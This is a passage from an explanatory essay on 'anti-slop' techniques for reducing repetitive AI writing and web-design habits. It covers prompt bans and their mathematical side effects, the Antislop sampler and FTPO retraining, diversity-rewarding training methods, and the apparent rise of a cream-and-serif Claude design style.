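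Failed bans were most likely to backfire on words that the model was unlikely to use anyway. For the 1,004 words with a P₀ below 0.2, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures, so these bans had little net effect. This is an argument against copying a list of tells that somebody compiled for another model. The user's own model probably rarely writes many of the listed words, and banning those could do little except introduce a few of them.

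Rana also compared the model's internal processing when it obeyed the instruction and when it failed. The difference appeared in the last six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 successive layers. There, the parts of the model that draw on learned associations pushed towards the forbidden word in both groups, but more strongly in the failures. The parts that bring in information from the prompt pushed against the word, but less strongly in the failures. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so that imbalance does not explain why it failed.

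Rana's task differs from anti-slop work because the forbidden word was usually the only good answer, as with the capital of France. A model told to avoid Inter can choose from many other fonts, so that ban should be easier to obey, although nobody has run Rana's test on fonts.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report that an instruction not to mention something backfired in most of the nine open models they tested. They gave each model a topic and the instruction "Do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the probability of X. The effect was strongest when that text was about a related subject and weakest when it repeated what came before. This might matter for system prompts, since a long conversation often separates them from the next answer.

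However, their main measure compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest stretches of text, not with its probability when there is no ban, so a high score could just mean that the prompt had mentioned the word recently. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, were also never trained to follow instructions. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models and the one that did so well at Taboo, which showed little or no effect.

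Bans can therefore backfire, but the evidence comes mainly from small or old models and artificial tasks. In tests of newer models, banning a word or punctuation mark by name usually made it much rarer. These tests don't include the latest Claude and GPT models, but there is little reason to expect them to be worse at following a simple ban. For current models, the effects of following a ban are a more serious problem than failure to follow it.

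### Obeying and moving to the next favourite

A ban can succeed completely and still not add variety, as shown by the earlier example of three equally suitable fonts, say Inter, Space Grotesk and Lora. After preference training exaggerated the model's existing preferences, it used Inter on 78% of its pages, Space Grotesk on 17% and Lora on 5%, and the match rate was 64.1%.

If the developer bans Inter, and the model always obeys and keeps the other two fonts in the same proportion to each other, Space Grotesk rises to 77% and Lora to 23%. The match rate becomes 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.7% using the unrounded shares, so the pages are slightly more alike than before the ban. If the developer then notices all the Space Grotesk and bans that too, every page will use Lora and the match rate will be 100%.

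With a different starting point, the ban has the opposite effect and makes the pages far more varied. Suppose the model uses Inter on 50% of its pages and each of fifty other fonts on 1%. The match rate is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 25.5%. Banning Inter raises each of the other fonts to 2% and lowers the match rate to 50 × 0.02² = 2%.

Both sets of numbers are invented, but a general condition explains the difference. Let p be the favourite's share, and let R be the match rate among the pages that don't use the favourite. Before the ban, the overall match rate is

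p² + (1 − p)²R

After the ban, only the other pages' pattern remains, so the match rate is R. The ban adds variety if R is lower than the old match rate, which simplifies to

R < p / (2 − p)

In the three-font example, R is 0.647 and the right-hand side is 0.641, so the ban narrowly fails. In the fifty-font example, R is 0.02 and the right-hand side is 0.33, so the ban succeeds. A ban can therefore add variety if the favourite has a large share and the model spreads the rest of its choices over many alternatives. It will do little or nothing if the model has a strong second favourite.

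A model that only partly follows a ban can produce more varied output than one that follows it fully. If the ban in the three-font example reduced Inter's share only to 39%, Space Grotesk would have 47% and Lora 14%, and the match rate would fall to 39%. The ideal rule would be to use Inter less often, and some software for blocking phrases during sampling can do something close to this.

These calculations assume the simplest case, in which the remaining options keep their relative shares. The wording of a ban can also affect which alternative the model uses. Counting how often the model uses each option before and after the ban would show whether the shares changed.

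### Does this happen in practice?

A model told to avoid something may use a substitute more often, and there is some evidence of this in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that when researchers banned the name Elara, another name, Hemlock, became more common. The paper calls this the balloon effect, since squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. It predicts that words will behave the same way, so a ban on "shimmer" should produce more "glimmer", but says this hypothesis needs testing for each kind of phrase. Replacing a phrase is harder than replacing a name, because the rest of the sentence may have to change too.

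The same paper looked at the openings of sentences that mark a turning point in a story. Models from different developers shared the same habits. The most common Spanish opening appeared in the output of all 20 models, and the most common French one in the output of 19. Instructions against overused names or clichés mostly had no effect on these habits or made them worse. In one case, an anti-slop prompt that didn't mention these openings raised the concentration from 32.5% to 53.8%.

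The best-known example in web design is the font Space Grotesk. In a prompt reproduced in levix's Chinese-language post *通过 Claude Skills 提升前端设计质量*, Rajasekaran bans Inter and then writes, "You still tend to converge on common choices (Space Grotesk, for example)". The word "still" suggests that Anthropic had seen Claude switch from one default font to another. Anthropic hasn't published counts of the fonts Claude chose before and after the ban.

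Colours can shift in the same way. Anthropic warns that telling Claude Opus 4.8 "don't use cream" tends to move it to another fixed palette. As in the three-font example, this could happen if nearly all the pages without cream would have been, say, white and blue. With cream banned, the model would almost always choose white and blue.

Anthropic says the same about "make it clean and minimal", so the problem isn't limited to bans. Both instructions leave the palette open, and the model uses whichever one is now most likely. Opus 4.8 also follows instructions literally, particularly at settings that allow it less thinking, and doesn't extend a rule from one item to another, so it is unlikely to treat a ban on cream as an objection to fixed palettes in general.

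### Telling a model not to repeat itself

A developer could try to prevent this by banning repetition itself, as the first version of the Frontend Design skill did. Justin Wetch, who rewrote the skill, objected that a model can't obey that instruction without memory of its earlier pages.

The objection is sound. Claude can still guess which fonts it tends to overuse, but if every copy makes the same guess, they will all avoid Space Grotesk and may all choose the same replacement.

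The rule to use Inter less often has the same problem. A model that should use Inter on 39% of its pages can't determine whether the current page should be one of them without an external source of randomness or a list of what it has already made. An agent that can open its earlier pages in a project folder has such a list, so the instruction makes sense for it.

### Prohibitions, examples and judgement

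If prohibitions are unreliable, developers can show the model what they want instead. Anthropic says that users who find Opus 4.8's answers too long tend to get better results from positive examples of suitably concise writing than from negative examples or instructions about what not to do. It gives no figures, but a plausible reason is that an example shows the length the user wants, which an instruction like "Don't over-explain" leaves open.

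For design work with Opus 4.8, the same Anthropic guide still recommends the familiar bans on certain fonts and purple gradients, alongside more specific directions.

Anthropic reports in its July 2026 article on newer models that examples of how to use a tool restricted Claude to a narrow range of approaches. This fits with the advice on concision, because examples make the model's output resemble them, which helps if every answer should have a similar length but not if every website should look different.

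Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt by over 80% and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This shows that the newer models did not need most of the old text, but not that bans in particular were useless, because Anthropic also removed examples and repeated instructions and moved some guidance into skills that load when needed. Coding evaluations also may not detect changes in style.

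One of the replaced instructions told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never to write long ones. That was wrong for complicated code and for users who like detailed comments, and it could clash with users' own instructions. The new prompt instead tells Claude to write code that "reads like the surrounding code" and to match how heavily that code is commented. Claude's commenting should now vary with each project's habits, whereas under the old rule it would leave comments out of every project unless someone objected.

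## Can the repeated patterns be removed by changing how the model samples or is trained?

Banning a word in a prompt doesn't prevent the model from using it. People who run a model themselves, unlike users of the ChatGPT and Claude apps, can also change how the software picks each token or retrain the model so that the words it overuses become less likely.

### Making every choice more random

The simplest change is to raise the temperature, a sampling setting, which makes the model's probabilities more even. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example of three equally suitable fonts, preference training cubed the probabilities, so a temperature of 3 restores the original figures by taking the cube root.

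Temperature affects every token, including those where only one option makes sense. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99%, and 100 wrong ones share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 3, the right token's probability falls to 18%, and the sentence or the page's code soon breaks. Discarding unlikely tokens first prevents much of this damage, but it also discards the unusual names and fonts the user wanted.

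D K and Hatzel (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* that neither raising the temperature nor telling the model what to avoid did much to vary the plots. They took a story and asked which of two others, written for the same prompt, was closer to it in plot. When one of the two came from the same model as the first story, that story was closer 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. For human authors, the figure was 30.8%.

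### Blocking phrases while the model writes

Software can also target particular words. The crudest method, token banning, stops the model from using a banned word's first token. But "catatonic" may begin with the token "cat", so banning "catatonic" also removes "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. When Paech and colleagues banned 8,000 patterns this way in Google's model gemma-3-12b, the model's writing-quality score fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. Its text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

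Their Antislop sampler waits for the whole pattern to appear before it acts:

1. The model writes as usual, while the software records each token and the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. The software searches the new text for anything on the ban list. "Cat" doesn't trigger a ban on "catatonic".
3. If it finds a banned pattern, it goes back to the pattern's first token and multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s). The ban strength, s, runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a practically complete ban).
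4. It discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, then picks again from the rest.
5. If it picks the same token again, it lets the pattern stand, because otherwise it could go back forever.

The fourth step can save a banned word that the text needs. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the ban list. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", which triggers the ban. "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely token, "Mural", had 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the new value for "Tapestry" is

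0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099

The software discards tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. "Mural" has about a twentieth (0.0005 / 0.0099 ≈ 0.05), so only "Tapestry" is left and the essay keeps its subject.

More generally, the model is certain to keep a banned word that was more than 10^(10s)/f times as likely as the best alternative, where f is the fraction in step 4. Here that limit is 1,000, and "Tapestry" was 1,980 times as likely as "Mural". At s = 0.4 the limit rises to 100,000, so "Mural" would remain a candidate. In the paper's tests, this strength removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories but still let the model use a banned phrase when the prompt demanded it three times.

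If there are good alternatives, even a weak ban can remove a word completely. In the earlier example, the model names the princess Elara 60% of the time and uses four other names 10% of the time each. At s = 0.2, Elara's probability drops to 0.6%, which is less than a tenth of any other name's, so the software discards it. The match rate falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the same as under a total ban.

A still weaker ban would add more variety. At s = 0.05, the software multiplies Elara's probability by 0.32. It picks again only in the 60% of stories where her name came up, and it chooses her again in about a third of those. She then appears in 19% of the stories and each other name in about 20%, for a match rate of 0.20, the lowest possible with five names. Paech and colleagues looked for the setting that best suppressed the listed patterns, which may not be the one that makes stories differ most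 from each other.

The sampler can also block sentence constructions that are written as search patterns. With a few such patterns, it removed every matching "It's not X, it's Y" construction from the output of Qwen3-4B, a small model.

Going back repeatedly slows the sampler. Banning 1,000 patterns cut its speed by 69%, so the same story would take about 3 times as long. Banning 8,000 cut it by 96%, so the story would take about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases, since few people need such long lists and the software could be more efficient.

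The sampler was tested only on stories, but it should work on font names too. The software ignores a banned string inside a longer word, so a ban on "Inter" wouldn't affect "internal". A purple gradient is harder to block because a model can write the same colour as a name, a numerical code or a Tailwind class.

### Training the model to avoid the patterns

To avoid the loss of speed, Paech and colleagues use the sampler to produce training data. Each time it goes back, it has found a place where the model was about to use a banned pattern, along with some plausible alternatives. Their training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), uses three things from each such place:

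- the text so far, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"
- the rejected token, "Elara"
- several chosen tokens, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

FTPO works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely. For each chosen token c, let Δ_c be its logit minus that of the rejected token. Training tries to minimise

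L_pref = Σ w_c · log(1 + e^(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

where m is the margin by which a chosen token should win. The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A chosen token that is level with Elara or behind her has full weight. The weight then shrinks as the token pulls ahead, and reaches zero once it leads by the full margin.

The default margin is 2, which makes a chosen token about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. If each of the four alternatives had exactly that margin over Elara and no other names were possible, the model would still pick Elara about 3% of the time.

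Two penalties limit side effects:

L = L_pref + 0.05 · L_target + 0.4 · L_nontarget

L_target applies to the chosen and rejected tokens. It is zero while a token's logit stays within 0.5 of its original value, then grows with the square of any further movement. L_nontarget applies to the rest of the vocabulary and penalises any movement. Both penalties apply to logits rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to 1, so making "Elara" less likely changes the probabilities of unrelated words. Penalising those changes would shift the unrelated words' logits unnecessarily.

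Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. When the two outputs differ only in their final token, the DPO loss is

log(1 + e^(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)))

where Δ_ref is the gap between the two logits in the original model, and β controls how closely the new model should stay to the old one. This loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so training never quite stops pushing the tokens apart. It also depends only on the gap, so both logits can drift a long way as long as the rejected one falls further. DPO uses one chosen token per example, whereas FTPO raises several at once.

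Tests with parts of FTPO switched off suggest that its safeguards protect writing quality. With a margin so large that the training updates almost never stopped, gemma-3-12b's writing-quality score fell from 67.9 to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words. Without the penalty on chosen and rejected tokens, the score was 39.7. Making that penalty eight times as strong gave a score of 69.7 but removed only 56% of the banned patterns, compared with 85% at the default setting.

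### How well did the retraining work?

The table shows the main results for gemma-3-12b. Suppression is the percentage drop in how often banned patterns appear. Lexical diversity measures the variety of words and short phrases, with the original model set at 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

| Version | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
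|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
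| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO removed more of the banned patterns than DPO at every list length and did less damage. The FTPO version trained on 2,000 patterns still lost three points on MMLU and nearly four on long stories, while the one trained on 8,000 lost nothing on either test. There is no obvious reason for a shorter list to do more harm, so some of these differences may be noise.

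The table also somewhat understates how well DPO can work, because all three DPO runs used a β of 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO with a β of 1.0 removed 75% of the banned patterns and kept the loss of quality below 1%. FTPO was still clearly better, removing 94% in that test.

FTPO removed 89% of banned patterns from Mistral-Small but only 66% from Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama model tended to become repetitive during training, so Paech and colleagues retrained only its output layer.

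GPT-5 judged writing quality on six criteria, five of which were spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency and repetition. These scores are good evidence that FTPO didn't break the model, because a broken model would make mistakes in these areas. They are weaker evidence that people would find the stories better or less generic. Paech and colleagues call for human raters and for tests outside creative writing.

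### What took the place of the banned patterns?

A 90% fall in banned patterns doesn't measure what the model writes instead, and the paper's appendices don't list the replacements. Paech and colleagues evidently expected new slop to appear after the ban. According to a comment in the settings file for the 2,000-pattern run, extra rounds "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned". But the same file sets the number of new patterns to ban in later rounds to zero.

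The FTPO loss also doesn't prevent a new favourite, because it compares each chosen token only with Elara. If Freya is already much more likely than Isolde, both can beat Elara by the full margin while Freya appears in most of the stories.

The lexical diversity scores wouldn't detect a model replacing Elara with Freya in every story, because each story would contain as many different words as before. *SlopBench* (2026), which compares models by their repetitive habits, gives another reason for caution about these scores, because every model it tested scored as more diverse than the human writing used for comparison.

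The fingerprints of overused patterns give better evidence. After FTPO, gemma-3-12b's fingerprint was closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's was. Any strong new habits should have shown up in the fingerprint. However, the comparison uses only the ranking of the patterns, so it can't show how heavily the model overuses the top ones.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* includes an independent test of a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, after FTPO. In about 200 stories, retraining roughly halved the match rate for characters' names, a measure of repetition, from 0.091 to 0.044. Elara, previously the second most common name with 42 characters, dropped out of the top three. Tiber remained the most common name but fell from 68 characters to 47, and no new name became as common as Tiber had been.

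The paper nevertheless concludes that the model develops new favourites after FTPO, as it does after a ban in the prompt. Its main example is the name Fitzwilliam, which the retrained model gave to 51 characters. But the retrained model did this only when the prompt also banned its 20 most common names. The ordinary Gemma used Fitzwilliam 36 times under a similar ban, so the prompt is the more likely cause.

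The retraining also halved the concentration of sentence openings in English but left the most common Spanish opening unchanged. Removing repeated patterns in several languages would probably require training examples in each.

Some signs of AI writing are in the plot, so banning phrases doesn't remove them. *StoryScope* (2026) used Gemini to edit clichés, purple prose and other surface faults out of 278 of Gemini's own stories. A classifier using only narrative features, such as how openly a story states its theme, scored 95.5% at detecting the originals and 93.9% at detecting the edited versions. (The score, macro-F1, balances missed AI stories against false alarms.) Gemini's edits may have been imperfect, but even removing every cliché would leave the plots unchanged.

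### Removing the source of a habit

If developers know where a habit came from, they can remove its cause. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that had favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. The filtering required some judgement, because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

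GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to use a prompt instruction to suppress the goblins in Codex, much like the hot-fixes Breunig found in Claude's prompts. OpenAI expects its training changes to make goblins less common but has not published counts for any model trained since.

A repeated pattern can come from a small part of the training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories with requests such as "Write a story." Half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker". They also searched the public data from Olmo 3's later training and found that only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% among the preferred answers in preference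 training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

Deleting the 3,053 lighthouse stories would be easy, but it might not make the model's stories more varied. Training turned a small minority of examples into the model's usual story, and it could do the same with another minority. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which appear in many of the other stories. If so, retraining might just replace the lighthouse with another safe subject, such as a baker in a mountain village. Retraining Olmo 3 without the lighthouse stories would test this.

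### Rewarding variety

Developers can also train a model for variety without listing banned patterns. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pool of answers to the same request. It marks a good answer that differs from the others as preferred, and a poor answer that resembles the others as rejected. This counteracts typicality bias, since unusual answers win comparisons they would normally lose. Stories became 74.6% more diverse by the paper's measure, while judges preferred them about as often as stories from standard training. If developers draw new pools as training goes on, a newly favoured pattern would become common, and answers that use it would start to lose comparisons.

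*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning by rewarding diversity as well as quality. A trained model judges whether answers differ in meaning, not just wording, so replacing "shimmer" with "glimmer" should add no reward. On five tests of creative writing and instruction following, the method produced better and more novel answers than rewarding quality alone. It also improved results on competition maths, perhaps because a model that tries different approaches is more likely to find one that works.

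*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds rewards for novelty and surprise to training, because a set of answers can be varied without any of them being original. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains a model on texts with their creative passages marked, so that it can learn where to be inventive. This might suit a product page that needs an unusual headline but should show the price in the usual way.

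Rewarding randomness alone works badly. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) trained small models from scratch with a bonus for spreading probability over many tokens. With the largest bonus, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.28 to 0.80. But perplexity on real text rose from 48 to 787, which means the model predicted each token about as poorly as if it were choosing among 787 equally likely ones. Much of the extra variety was therefore probably nonsense.

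The same problem affects claims that later training destroys variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures variety only among answers of acceptable quality, and finds that every kind of later training increased it in creative writing. Reinforcement learning methods increased it more than supervised fine-tuning did. A diversity method should therefore have to produce a wider variety of good answers than a well-trained ordinary model does, which is harder than producing more varied text.

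### Training on one author's books

Another approach replaces the model's style with a particular person's. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

The researchers bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words that made sense on their own. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each excerpt, then trained the model to produce the original excerpt when given the description and a request to write it up in the author's style at a given length. This technique, called instruction back-translation, turns books into training examples without anyone having to write new prompts. The median cost of training the model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author.

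The researchers tested the models on descriptions of excerpts they had kept out of the training data. They also checked that the models weren't copying the authors' original excerpts. The overlap in wording was between 0.16 and 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts that ordinary models wrote from a prompt with 20 samples of the author's work. It flagged 3% of those from the fine-tuned models, and a second detector, GPTZero, flagged none. Expert readers strongly preferred human writing to the prompted excerpts but preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to human writing.

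Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high Pangram score and expert readers' dislike of an excerpt. Afterwards they accounted for 1.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning removed the faults rather than just hiding them. They may be right, but Pangram flagged so few of the fine-tuned excerpts that there was little left for clichés to account for.

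The fine-tuned models learned from an author's writing instead of a list of banned phrases, so they also picked up sentence rhythm and other habits that a list would miss. But each model produced only one excerpt for the study, so the results can't show whether its outputs resemble one another. For example, a model trained on Atwood's books might well reuse the same few character names from one story to the next.

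Fine-tuning can also help people keep their own style when they use AI as an editor. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trains a small add-on for each user to rewrite AI-edited text in that person's style. In its demonstrations, even the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, left one of the listed tells in a sample. Larger versions weren't always better at removing tells, as the one with 1.5 billion parameters left fewer on average than the one with 3 billion.

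## Do anti-slop rules lead to a new uniform style?

Claude's web pages are the best-documented case of one AI style replacing another. In October 2025, people recognised them by the typeface Inter and purple gradients on white. By May 2026, the telltale signs were cream backgrounds, terracotta accents and serif headlines. In between, Anthropic had published rules against Inter and purple gradients, and its design skill had spread widely. The new style clearly came after the rules, but there is much less evidence that the rules caused it.

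### From purple to cream

Chris Coyier described the new look in May 2026 on the blog of CodePen, a site where people share web code. He opened the website of a café at the airport in Bend, Oregon, and immediately thought of Claude Code. Another Bend restaurant's site and a template Claude had helped him design looked much the same. The signs included a headline with one italic word and a tiny line of capitals above it, a solid button beside an outlined one, and cards that react when the mouse passes over them. Coyier thought the look was more common than Bootstrap or Tailwind UI, two older sets of ready-made components, had ever been.

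Coyier also found the new designs much nicer than earlier ones, though the restaurants' sites had basic faults. The café's menu links stopped working on its gallery page, and the other restaurant used grey text too pale to read comfortably. Coyier judged from their appearance that Claude had built both sites but didn't confirm it, so the template is firmer evidence, although it is only one design.

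In June, Kyle Chayka wrote about the look in *The New Yorker*. Simson's *The vibes are off* gives the article's title as "The A.I.-Design Aesthetic That's Taking Over the Internet". The passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic* mentions cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents, large serif headlines with italics, widely spaced subheadings and strips of text like a news channel's ticker. Chayka connects the look with the spread of Claude Design and considers it as noticeable as the em dashes in AI prose.

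Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 4.8 confirms much of this. It describes a persistent house style with a cream background (close to the web color #F4F1EA), headlines in Georgia, Fraunces or Playfair, single words in italics, and a terracotta or amber accent. Anthropic thinks this style suits magazines, hotels and portfolios but not dashboards, developer tools, finance or healthcare. The guide gives no counts, but Anthropic can run its model thousands of times, so its description of the model's defaults is better evidence than the impressions of a designer who has noticed a few websites.

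### How Anthropic revised its list

Anthropic rewrote its Frontend Design skill no later than 17 June 2026. In the new text, Anthropic wrote that AI-generated design was clustering around three looks:

- a cream background, a high-contrast serif headline and a terracotta accent
- a near-black background with a single accent in acid green or vermilion
- a page like a broadsheet newspaper, with thin lines, square corners and dense columns

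Anthropic called these looks "defaults rather than choices" and said they appeared regardless of subject. Claude should still use them if the user asks for them in the brief. The new text didn't mention Inter or purple.

It also changed how Claude should work. Claude first writes a short plan with four to six named colours, the typefaces, a layout and one memorable "signature" element. It then works through a similar request to see whether it would arrive at a similar design, and revises any part of the plan that looks like a default.

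A second revision followed within three months. It appears in a copy of Anthropic's *frontend-design skill* from 10 September 2026, and a directory entry for the skill that gives 21 August as the last update already summarises some of the additions. In this version, Anthropic notes that the terracotta accent is often close to #D97757, the accent colour of Claude's interface, so using it on another website reveals that the model was involved. The list also has two new groups. The first covers identical rounded cards with the same soft grey shadow, and decorative gradients. The second covers small details that appear whatever the subject, such as a line of spaced capitals above every heading, dots between short pieces of information, and arrows at the end of links.

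Anthropic now called the items on the list "traits" instead of "looks". A page can't have both a cream and a near-black background, but a cream page can also have identical cards and a line of capitals above every heading. Someone who avoids all three June looks might therefore still build a page that people recognise as AI-made.

Rounded cards and gradients were among the first widely named signs of an AI-made page. Their return to the list suggests that models started using the cream style while still producing parts of the old one.

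Anthropic was also advising against things it had once recommended, as the table shows. The first four recommendations come from Rajasekaran's guide, and the fifth from the system prompt quoted in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*. A monospace typeface gives every character the same width, as in most code.

| Earlier recommendation | Later warning |
|---|---|
| Fraunces, for an editorial look (October 2025) | Fraunces is an overused font (April 2026) |
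| Dominant colours with sharp accents (October 2025) | Near-black with one bright accent is a default (June 2026) |
| A headline typeface paired with a monospace one (October 2025) | Monospace for small data labels is a default (by September 2026) |
| Layered gradients, for atmosphere and depth (October 2025) | Decorative gradient washes are a default (by September 2026) |
| Slightly tinted blacks and whites (April 2026) | Tinted near-black in place of black is a default (by September 2026) |

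If Claude followed the advice so consistently that the results became recognisable, we would expect matches like these. However, both lists are long, so some overlap would happen by chance, and much of the advice never became a known habit. Only two of the 14 typefaces Rajasekaran recommended, Fraunces and Playfair, are in the house style that Anthropic describes for Opus 4.8.

Animation is a similar but less clear-cut case. Anthropic's page about the first version of the skill lists scroll-triggered interactions among the skill's main design areas. By September, Anthropic regarded sections that fade and slide into view as a generic default, as well as hover effects on every card, which had annoyed Coyier. But Rajasekaran had already preferred one well-planned animation to many scattered ones, so Claude may have been overdoing the original advice.

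### What Claude builds without design instructions

If loading the rules produces the cream style, the style should disappear when nobody loads them. The *Claude Frontend Aesthetics Benchmark* offers a small test of this. It gave Claude ten requests that each named a type of page, such as "Create a single-file HTML landing page for a coffee shop", and asked for a polished result without specifying colours, fonts or layout.

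Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged screenshots of the pages. Each model judged every page twice, once as a branding agency critic and once as a web developer, for a total of 60 evaluations. The average originality score was 4.6 on a scale from 1 (a completely generic template) to 10 (highly distinctive).

| Page | Originality | Look, as the judges described it |
|---|---|---|
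| Personal blog | 6.5 | Cream and terracotta, serif headline with one italic word |
| Coffee shop | 6.0 | Cream and brown, serif headings with italic words |
| Boutique hotel | 5.7 | Cream or beige with charcoal, serif headings |
| Sneaker brand | 5.3 | Near-black with a neon yellow-green accent |
| Admin panel | 4.3 | Dark grey with gold, serif page titles |
| Shop product page | 4.0 | White and black with yellow, serif product name |
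| Fitness dashboard | 4.0 | Dark navy with neon accents |
| Documentation | 3.5 | Dark navy with blue |
| SaaS product | 3.3 | Dark with purple |
| Settings page | 3.0 | Off-white with green |

The blog fits the first look on Anthropic's June list almost exactly, and the sneaker page fits the second. It also has the kind of scrolling ticker strip that Chayka found inexplicable. So both looks can appear without a skill file.

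The pages also show the old style. Inter appears on eight of the ten, the SaaS page is purple, and cards are everywhere. The benchmark lists neither Fraunces nor Georgia among the fonts. Cream appears mostly where a human designer might have chosen it, on the blog, café and hotel pages, whereas Anthropic says its three looks appear regardless of subject. The benchmark doesn't list the version of Claude that built the pages. It may have been a model earlier than Opus 4.8, in which the new style was only partly developed.

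Ten pages are too few to show how often Claude uses any of these styles. The benchmark has only one page per request, so it can't show whether Claude would give ten cafés the same design. It also includes no human-made pages for comparison.

### The case for blaming the rules

Coyier thought the look appeared around the time Anthropic began promoting skills and made one for design. The designs seemed to come from strict prompts with very few options. Rajasekaran's list of three editorial fonts fits that description, since two of them, Playfair Display and Fraunces, are now part of the house style.

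The other looks on the June list also have some basis in the early rules. Rajasekaran suggested drawing on the colour themes of code editors, many of which put bright text on a dark background. The first skill's extreme tones included an editorial one, which would suit both the cream pages with large serifs and the newspaper layout.

The bans could also have contributed. If cream was already Claude's second most common choice, banning purple and white would have made it the most common, just as banning Inter led to Space Grotesk in the earlier example.

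But the early rules never mentioned cream or terracotta. Rajasekaran told Claude to create atmosphere with gradients and patterns instead of defaulting to solid colours, which seems to conflict with a plain cream background. Georgia, the first headline font that Anthropic lists for Opus 4.8, isn't among the recommended typefaces. It also comes installed on many computers, which makes it close to the system fonts that Rajasekaran banned.

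The first skill also listed art deco among its 11 tones, but nobody complains that the web is filling up with art deco. If the skill caused the new style, that still doesn't explain why Claude kept choosing the editorial tone.

The biggest problem with attributing the cream style to anti-slop rules is that Anthropic describes it as Opus 4.8's default, which developers have to override. Rules can't directly affect a page if they weren't in the model's instructions. They could affect it indirectly if Anthropic trained later models on pages that earlier models had built under the rules. OpenAI found this kind of loop when it investigated why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, but Anthropic hasn't said whether anything similar happened with its designs.

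The timing doesn't settle whether the rules led to a new uniform style, because Anthropic released several new models in the same months. Outsiders also can't tell which rules, if any, shaped a given page. A registry lists copies of Anthropic's skill in 38 other code repositories. Of the 20 copies it shows in detail, only three match the current text, and one last matched the original in January 2026.

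### Training for good taste

Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 needs less prompting than earlier models to avoid generic design. Anthropic probably achieved this through training, which would have required people or models to judge which pages looked better.

The benchmark's judges rated the new style as more original, giving the three cream pages with serif headings an average of 6.1 for originality and the other seven 3.9. When asked what made the pages distinctive, they mentioned serif typography most often, in 24 observations, and many of these also mentioned its italic words. By September, Anthropic was listing a single italic word in a headline among the most common signs of a generated page.

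The scores partly reflect the type of page, since few people expect a settings page to be original. Even so, in all six evaluations of the coffee shop page, the judges called its colours and typography deliberate but said the design could belong to any coffee shop. Across the benchmark, they said in 58 of the 60 evaluations that the design could belong to any similar site. The judges were rewarding pages for looking carefully designed rather than for looking different from other pages.

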